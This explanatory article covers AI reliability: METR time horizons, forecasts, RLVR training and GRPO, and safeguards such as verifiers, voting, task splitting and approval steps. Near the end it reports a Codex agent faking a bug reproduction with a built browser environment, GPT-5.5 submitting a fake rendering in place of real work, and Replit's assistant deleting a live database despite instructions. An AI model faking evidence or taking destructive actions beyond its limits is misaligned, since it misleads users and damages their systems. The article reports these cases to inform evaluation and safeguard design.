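| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% | 9 seconds |

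METR tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same version of the suite. From the first model to the second, the 50% horizon doubled about every 4.5 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.2 months. These rates are close enough to support METR's claim, but over three years the difference left the 80% horizon far behind. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are noisy, and METR soon lowered the model's 50% horizon to about 12 hours, which would narrow the gap only slightly.

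Results on individual tasks suggest that there is a real gap between what a model can do sometimes and what it can do reliably. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

METR has good reason not to publish 99% horizons. Taken literally, the ones implied by its fitted curves would mean that Claude Opus 4.6 was less dependable on half-minute tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. More likely, a few short tasks are faulty or unusually hard. If a model fails those but succeeds on much longer ones, the fitted curve flattens and its 99% point moves towards zero.

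Suppose a model completes week-long tasks half the time, and the 50% and 80% horizons both double every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then in about seven months models will complete week-long tasks 80% of the time. If it is 7% of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, that will take about 14 months. By the same calculation, reaching 99% would take about two years in the first case and nearly four in the second, but those estimates depend on a part of the curve relating success rate to task length that nobody has measured.

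People don't succeed every time either, especially on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The essay estimates that models will match people on tasks of every length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

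For many jobs, human performance is a fairer standard than a fixed 80% success rate. But the new horizon is the point where two fitted curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a tiny change in either one moves that point a long way. METR's testers were also new to each task, so experienced staff would probably have failed less often.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a computer can mark. Progress appears more slowly on tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review on two of the judgment tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than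 people did.

The models are improving at this work too. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

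Epoch AI found a similar divide when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic marking makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without automatic marking.

Evidence from real work is starting to appear. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. A single time horizon for all of this work would therefore be a poor predictor of how agents perform on any one kind of task.

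Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the predictions of METR's trend. Naam estimates from a general index of benchmark scores that the best model in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The real horizon was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and about 9 minutes for Google's, so the estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

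The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks, and some of the tasks that employees gave the agents may have been impossible. METR's task lengths also assume a person new to the work. If OpenAI's lengths reflect the speed of its own staff, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers an hour or more. These differences could explain a large part of the 133-fold gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

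### How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a curve for the 80% horizon. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that the fastest version of the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes. The reader correctly doubted that any model would close the gap in time. In February 2026, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was still about an hour.

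In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025 as developers put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

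The opposite mistake, forecasting too little progress, followed within months. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Cotra had extended the trend since 2019 and added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

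The November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, suggests that the January forecast was too low and that the new guess may have been too high. The comparison is rough because the November update used a different set of tasks. Cotra had also warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such models, and that very long projects often break down into shorter ones. An agent that could reliably do two weeks of work might be able to help with a project of almost any length.

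Cotra's January forecast depended heavily on the choice of trend. If a horizon of five hours in mid-January doubles every 196 days, METR's figure for models since 2019, it reaches about 17 hours by the end of the year. If it doubles every 89 days, the figure for models since 2024, it reaches about 77 hours. The November result falls between the two projections. METR published the 89-day figure two weeks after Cotra's forecast.

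Few of these forecasts were about dependability. Greenblatt and Cotra both forecast the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and they missed in opposite directions. The *AI 2027* curve, which required success 80% of the time, was too optimistic, and Naam's figures suggest that forecasts applying METR's trend to everyday work are too. Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting when a model will succeed 99% of the time.

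## How does training turn occasional success into regular success?

If a model succeeds at a task now and then, developers can train it to succeed more often. The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. According to Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 applying RLVR to code, and in November their coding agents began to work most of the time.

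### How the training works

Each training step starts with a batch of tasks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 128 problems per step and had the model attempt each one eight times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in passing attempts become slightly more probable and those in failing attempts slightly less. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

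A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It gives each attempt the score

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in 16 passes, it scores about +3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If 15 pass, the single failure scores −3.9. The rarer result therefore has the larger effect.

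Every token in an attempt gets the same score, because the program has no information about which steps led to the result. Training therefore also makes pointless or mistaken steps in a passing attempt more likely. Over many attempts this mostly corrects itself, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

### Why the starting success rate matters

If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, then each reward equals the mean and all the scores are zero. GRPO learns nothing from that group. With G attempts and a success rate of p, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

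1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Useful groups, 8 attempts each | Useful groups, 16 attempts each | Useful groups, 512 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 99% |

With groups of 16, a developer needs about 108 attempts to get one useful group at a 1% success rate, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a rare success. At 0.01%, a group of 512 is about 32 times as likely to contain a success as a group of 16, but it also takes 32 times as many attempts.

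Developers can therefore use an early sign of success to judge whether training would take too much computing. Models with success rates of 1% and 0.01% will probably both score zero on a test with ten attempts, but the second needs almost 100 times as much computing to get started.

The last row of the table shows that the final improvements are also slow. A model that succeeds 99% of the time rarely produces a failure to learn from, so most attempts add little to its training.

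Developers save compute by training on tasks of moderate difficulty. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on simulated business tasks like those in Thinkingbox-Bench, they first estimated how often each model solved each task, then dropped tasks with a success rate below 8% or above 90%. In their largest run, they also replaced groups of attempts that all had the same result.

The formula applies to methods that compare attempts within a group. A method that penalises every failure can still provide some training signal when all the attempts fail, because it makes the approaches the model tried less likely. But ruling out one wrong answer usually gives little information about the right one.

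### Getting past a near-zero start

Easier tasks can get training started if they call for the same skill as the hard one. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small Qwen model a network of ten branches, each ten points long, leading out from a centre. The model had to find the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. It never succeeded, either with plain reinforcement learning or with three methods that researchers had designed to cope better with rare rewards.

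Two of those methods give credit for promising intermediate steps. They score a step by whether it changes the chance of eventual success, so they have nothing to measure when every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried having stronger models complete the attempts. This produced some credit at least half the time, but training still failed.

Plain reinforcement learning solved the hard task once the training mix included an equal number of easier networks, each with five branches of five points. Other easy networks didn't help. When the mix included two-branch networks, the model learned to try two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

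Partial credit can work when a program measures it directly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which a model writes a program, in an invented language, to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%.

All-or-nothing rewards alone failed on these puzzles. Rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Training succeeded when it started with this partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, so a developer who stopped at 400 would have concluded that the method didn't work. The rate then rose abruptly,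 and the trained model eventually solved the whole set.

Training can also start with worked examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

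The examples a model is trained on first can limit what later training achieves. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to work forwards through a problem, backwards from the answer, or both ways. During reinforcement learning, models taught one method improved only on the type of problem it suited, while a model taught both learned when to use each.

### Does training add new abilities?

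Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but adds no new abilities. They gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original, no matter how many attempts each gets.

The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models (the models before RLVR) overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern.

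Yue and colleagues ruled out lucky guesses as the explanation for this result by reading the models' working on the hardest school mathematics problems that each had solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a smaller Qwen model. On 29 problems, the model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. Much of the improvement from short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

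Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. They saw the same fall as Yue and colleagues when they trained a Qwen model with GRPO. Its pass@1 on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. But when they tracked individual problems, they found that the trained model could solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, although it could no longer solve a larger number of others.

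One explanation for the losses in pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is too much training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100%, so more training on that problem can hardly raise it and only makes the model favour a narrower set of approaches. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalising the failures, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

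The results also suggest stopping training early. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. That loss may not matter for a product that gives one answer, but it might matter to a developer planning further training, which could have built on the rare successes that were lost.

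Other researchers have trained for longer, and the best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and others. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but gains levelled off on others.

*BroRL* (2025) describes an attempt to get past that plateau, which came after about 3,000 steps. Continuing with 16 attempts per problem raised the average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02 and the programming score by 0.74 points. Using 512 attempts per problem raised the programming score by 1.48 points and the score on a set of reasoning puzzles by more than 1.5. Such small gains in average scores are weak evidence of new abilities.

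Controlled experiments give better evidence. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the answer-length limit, so the model had to invent shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

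On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at the basic rules and then learned to combine them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. After learning only single steps, the model rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts and also applied one kind of shortcut that the training had never required.

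Results for agents are less clear. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a Qwen model with a search tool. Some of the test questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve 81 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts, up from 77. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

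Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems, and this copy solved only 73 questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that the copy missed and missed one that the copy solved, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

By late 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. On problems that a model can already solve, ordinary RLVR mostly makes success more regular. It can also produce solutions that the starting model would almost never find, especially if the model can already do the individual steps and the training rewards combining them. The 2026 survey likewise concludes that the limits depend on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

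Calling such a solution "new" is partly a matter of definition, because no number of failed attempts proves that the starting model could never have found it. These experiments all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the balance may differ for the largest models, which developers can train for much longer.

Training on unfamiliar tasks may make it harder for developers to check a model's answers by reading its working. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR on tasks new to the base model changes the model's language more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The language of copies that differed only in their random seed also diverged, and the copies became less legible to one another.

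### Larger models and a model's own successes

A better base model succeeds more often before any RLVR, which makes the RLVR more productive because more groups contain a success. Larger models are usually better, as GPT-3's arithmetic showed, but size alone is not enough. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large-3 had a success rate of 4.7%, compared with 51.7% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B.

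Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own successes. They collect many attempts, discard the failures and train the model to reproduce the rest. This is simpler than reinforcement learning and often works well at first. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, it at first improved the model faster than reinforcement learning did, but then levelled off.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures. Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass, and an invalid step appears in four of the successes and six of the failures. Fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model to copy the invalid step in half the examples. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures. In the experiment, the fine-tuned model accumulated far more invalid steps than the model trained with GRPO.

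### Training for consistency

RLVR makes a model more consistent even though it doesn't directly reward consistency. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' results on MATH-500, the gap between pass@1 and pass@256 fell from 31.7 points to 15.5. Yue and colleagues found that training left more problems with success rates near 100% and fewer with rates of 10% or 20%, but also more at zero, so the model no longer solves some tasks that it used to solve occasionally.

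The usual reward values an increase in success rate from 50% to 60% the same as one from 90% to 100%. But the chance of eight successes in a row, called pass^8, rises by about one percentage point in the first case and 57 in the second. A developer who needs consistent success could therefore reward pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row, directly. If p is the success rate on a task, the slope of pass^k is k × p^(k−1). This reward therefore puts most of the weight on tasks that the model has nearly mastered and almost none on tasks at which it is still weak, so it would make more sense late in training.

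Li and colleagues trained Qwen models in the Thinkingbox environment using the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. They kept the training tasks separate from the test tasks and used only 187 training tasks in the largest run.

| Model | Success rate before training (%) | Success rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7 | 13.3 |

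Training put Qwen3.8-27B slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, although the lead is small enough to be due to chance.

The smallest model improved most where it already had some success. Its success rate rose from 20% to 42% on the online shop's tasks and from 5% to 15% on hotel bookings. On the other three companies' tasks, where it started at about 1% or 2%, it gained only one to four points. Li and colleagues had dropped tasks that the model almost never solved, so it probably trained on few tasks from those companies.

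They don't report pass^20 for the trained models, so it is unclear how much more consistent the training made them.

Consistency on training tasks also may not carry over to new tasks. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' main run, the success rate on training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69% to 77%, while the rate on new problems stayed at about 72%.

### Abilities that are hard to check

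RLVR needs a huge number of checks. One of Yue and colleagues' training steps involved 1,024 attempts. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, that step would take about 170 hours.

The checks must also be accurate, especially when the ability is new. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 17% are, and the training mostly reinforces mistakes. A flawed grader can therefore be good enough to improve an established ability but useless for developing one that has just begun to appear.

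This probably helps explain METR's finding that models progress more slowly on tasks that need judgment. The 2026 survey also reports that reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with problems that a program can check. Sun and colleagues point out that partial credit is easier to give for code than for mathematics, because tests provide it with almost no extra work, while grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of work.

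One response is to build an environment in which the results of messy work can be checked. Thinkingbox does this for office work by comparing the final database with the correct one. Checking only that the run ended normally and changed the database would have accepted 81% of the failures that Li and colleagues examined. For most tasks, though, the database comparison ignores the agent's final message, so training on it does not reward the agent for accurately describing what it did.

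Language models can grade work that has no such record. Li and colleagues used one to grade a few of their test tasks but avoided it elsewhere because its judgments vary. Developers have also long trained models to predict which answers people prefer and used the predictions as rewards. A model trained this way can learn to earn higher rewards without doing better work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite findings that training on human feedback makes answers less varied.

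Developers may also hope that training on checkable tasks improves other abilities. The survey cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several unrelated abilities more reliably than fine-tuning on examples did. But after Zhai and colleagues trained their agent to search, it could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems within 64 attempts, the same number as before.

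## When is an ability that sometimes fails worth using, and with what safeguards?

Few abilities become perfect even after training, so users have to decide whether the successes are worth the trouble of finding and fixing the failures. That depends on the success rate, how long the task would take a person, how long the model's answer takes to check, and how much damage an overlooked mistake would do.

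### The break-even rule

Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task. Asking the model and checking its answer takes c minutes, and if the answer is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. If the check is perfect and the model succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is

c + (1 − p) × H

If a person needs H minutes to do a task and c minutes to check the model's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the model fails, the average time is c + (1 − p)H, where p is the model's success rate. This is less than H when p is greater than c/H. For a 60-minute task with 15 minutes of checking, the model is worth trying if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At a 60% success rate, the average time falls to 39 minutes.

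A model can be useful even if it fails more often than not, as long as its answers are quick to check. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even a perfect model saves no time for a user who checks everything. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work.

A failed attempt may still be useful. If checking it takes 15 minutes and repairing it takes 30, the person finishes in 45 minutes instead of the 60 needed to start from scratch, so the model saves time even if it never gets the task completely right. But repairs can take longer than starting again, especially when the mistakes are hard to find.

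Real checks miss things. Let f be the share of failures that get past the check, and L the total cost of each one in minutes, including any work to put it right. The model then saves time on average if

p > 1 − (H − c) / ((1 − f) × H + f × L)

If the check on the 60-minute task misses 10% of failures and each missed failure leads to 600 minutes of lost time, the break-even success rate rises from 25% to about 61%. The table shows how this rate changes with the time lost per missed failure and the quality of the check.

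| Cost of each missed failure | Success rate needed if the check misses 10% of failures | Success rate needed if the check misses 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 25% |
| 10 hours | 61% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 93% | 62% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.3% | 93% |

If a check misses a tenth as many failures, an ability is worth using at a lower success rate. Making each missed failure a tenth as harmful lowers that threshold by about as much. A user who can't improve the check can therefore get much the same benefit by limiting the damage.

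The rule is based on averages, so it is too lenient when a single failure could ruin a company or injure somebody. Applying it also requires more information than most benchmark scores provide. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, provides more than a success rate by comparing the quality, speed and cost of work by experts and models.

### Retries and majority votes

If a user can recognise a good answer, the simplest safeguard is to try again. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success and the user can always tell right answers from wrong ones, five tries produce at least one right answer 99% of the time. In the example above, a user who keeps trying until an answer passes spends an average of 25 minutes on the task, compared with 39 for a user who tries once and does the work by hand if that fails.

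When nobody can check the answers, the user can ask several times and take the most common one, but this helps much less than being able to check. On a question with only two possible answers, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reaching 98% would take about 100 votes. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five is right just 32% of the time.

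Voting across repeated attempts works better when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets a calculation right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer will usually be the most common one.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose a model always solves 40% of tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the other 40% half the time. Its average success rate is still 60%, but five tries with a perfect verifier now solve only 79% of tasks. On two-answer questions, a majority vote of five stays at 60%, because on the uncertain questions the vote is still right only half the time.

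A failed attempt is evidence that the next one will fail too. Near GPT-5's 50% time horizon, METR found roughly equal shares of tasks that the model solved always, sometimes and never. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each "sometimes" task on any attempt, a second attempt after a failure would succeed only about 17% of the time. A user who needs 15 minutes to check an answer to a 60-minute task saves time on average only when the chance of success is above 25%, so that user is better off trying once and, if that fails, doing the work by hand.

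Trying a different model may work better than rerunning the same one. On Thinkingbox-Bench, for example, Kimi-K3 could solve most of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed. Rewording the prompt may also help, since a model can misread one wording the same way every time.

### What happens when the verifier is weak

More attempts always help when the verifier is perfect, but the benefit soon runs out when it is weak, because each extra attempt also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds on 60% of attempts, the first answer to pass is right 88% of the time, however many attempts the user allows. If the model succeeds on only 10% of attempts, the first answer to pass is right 36% of the time.

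Even so, a weak verifier can be very useful when combined with voting. If the same verifier screens the answers and a majority vote is taken among five that pass, the majority is right about 99% of the time at the 60% success rate. But this works only if the mistakes that get past the verifier are independent. If the model keeps making the same mistake and the verifier always passes it, the vote will select that mistake.

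Software tests are among the best automatic verifiers, but they still miss a lot. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. If an agent retries until the tests pass, a person would therefore still have to reject or revise many of its changes.

Judging other kinds of work is harder. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether the results meet a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes, as one example, a fake picture that GPT-5.5 produced in place of a real rendering of a 3D model. To catch it, a judge had to open the project in the right software and inspect the geometry. AI judges are bad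 at that for the same reason AI workers are, so the organisation uses its automated grader to track relative progress but not to replace human judges.

The same problem limits the use of one agent to review another. According to The Decoder, agents on the index work with a critic, a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. Most of the projects still fell short of a professional standard.

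An imperfect reviewer is still worth having if it catches mistakes that the worker would have missed. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the example of three agents that each have a 10% chance of making an error. The chance that at least one makes an error is 27%. A reviewer that catches half of all errors lowers the chance that an error remains to 14%.

A check is of little use if the agent can fabricate the evidence for it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex agent which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and produced a video that appeared to show the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake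 the result.

The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu says that using it still saved a lot of time. The break-even rule helps explain why. Finding one faulty change among many can take hours, while testing a suspected change takes minutes, so the agent is worth using even at a low success rate, as long as the user tests its answers.

Luu has since relied heavily on agents and on automated testing that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs. The approach comes from an earlier job at a chip designer, where about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for some 40 engineers, and nobody reviewed code by default. Luu believes that heavy testing can give better results than human review. This is one programmer's experience, but automated tests make a model's work easier to check, so the model can be useful at a lower success rate.

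### Splitting a task into checked steps

If a user checks only the final result of a long task, one early error can waste all the work after it. Small error rates compound over many steps, so the user may do better to split the task up and check each step.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would count as failure.

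MAKER uses a fresh call to a language model for every move. Each call receives only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position after it. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format. It keeps sampling responses until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step.

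If a single response is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes at each step raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than moderately long ones.

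Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and accepted each move once it led by three votes. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. More advanced reasoning models made about as many mistakes per step in earlier tests and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

Voting works only if each step is small. If the model gets 99% of moves right, its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right is 0.004%, so voting on whole sequences of that length would almost never select a correct one. The computation needed to reach a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of moves in each step.

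The errors were not fully independent, even on such a uniform task. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, and the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Discarding suspicious responses reduced these shared errors, because responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In a less uniform task, a single step on which the model usually makes the same mistake would be enough to make the whole process fail.

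MAKER's task also had advantages that most real tasks lack. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the software could check whether two answers matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle too. They wanted to show that a model can carry out a known plan reliably, and they treat devising the plan as a separate problem. An early version that split tasks up by itself gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that is a much simpler task than running a project or writing a report.

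Much ordinary work is hard to split because each step depends on the ones before it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a sales-tax decision into five parts, including classifying the product, finding the country whose rules apply and choosing the rate. If the classification is wrong, the error can affect all the later parts.

Splitting a task among several agents can even make results worse, because each handover may lose information or introduce a mistake. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites experiments on PlanCraft, a planning task whose steps must happen in strict order. Every way of dividing the task lowered performance, by 39% to 70% compared with a single agent. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that splitting has little advantage on tightly connected tasks, and warns that coordination failures can be harder to trace.

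It makes sense to split a task at points where the result so far can be checked. A company preparing a sales-tax return, for example, could check the product's classification against an official list before an AI agent chooses the rate. Dividing the choice of rate between two more agents would add a handover without adding a way to catch mistakes.

### Handing uncertain work to a person

Another safeguard is to use the model only for tasks it is likely to get right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent's stated confidence could help users decide whether to act on its work, verify it or do the task some other way.

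Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks. As before, a person takes 60 minutes per task, the model and the check together take 15, and the check misses 10% of failures, each of which adds 600 minutes. Using the model for every task then takes an average of 60.6 minutes per task, slightly longer than not using it at all.

Now suppose the model can accurately predict its chance of success on each task, which is 90% for half of the tasks and 30% for the rest. If the model does the 90% tasks and a person does the others, the average falls to about 43 minutes. Knowing where the model tends to fail has made it worth using, even though it has not become any better at the tasks.

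This works only if the model's confidence differs between tasks it gets right and tasks it gets wrong. A model that was right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would be accurate on average but wouldn't help a user choose which tasks to give it. Users can also sort tasks by keeping a record of which kinds the model fails. For example, a company might let an agent answer questions about delivery dates and send complaints to its staff.

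An agent has to hand a task over to a person early enough for the handover to be useful. If it works for an hour and then passes on a half-finished job, the person has to reconstruct what it did and may take longer than if they had started from scratch.

### Approval steps and reversible actions

If an agent can act on its own, checking its work afterwards may be too late. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite its instructions. A later check could have revealed the loss but not prevented it.

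Suppose an agent's mistakes take effect before anyone sees them, and losing a database would set a company back 1,000 hours of work. If every failure on a 60-minute task did that much damage, then by the break-even rule the agent would need a success rate above 99.9% to be worth using. Most failures are far less harmful, but a user doesn't know in advance which ones will be severe.

The incident also shows that an instruction is a weak safeguard, because a model can fail to follow it, just as it can fail at any other part of a task. It is safer to give the agent an account without permission to delete live data, because the database will then reject a delete command whatever the model does.

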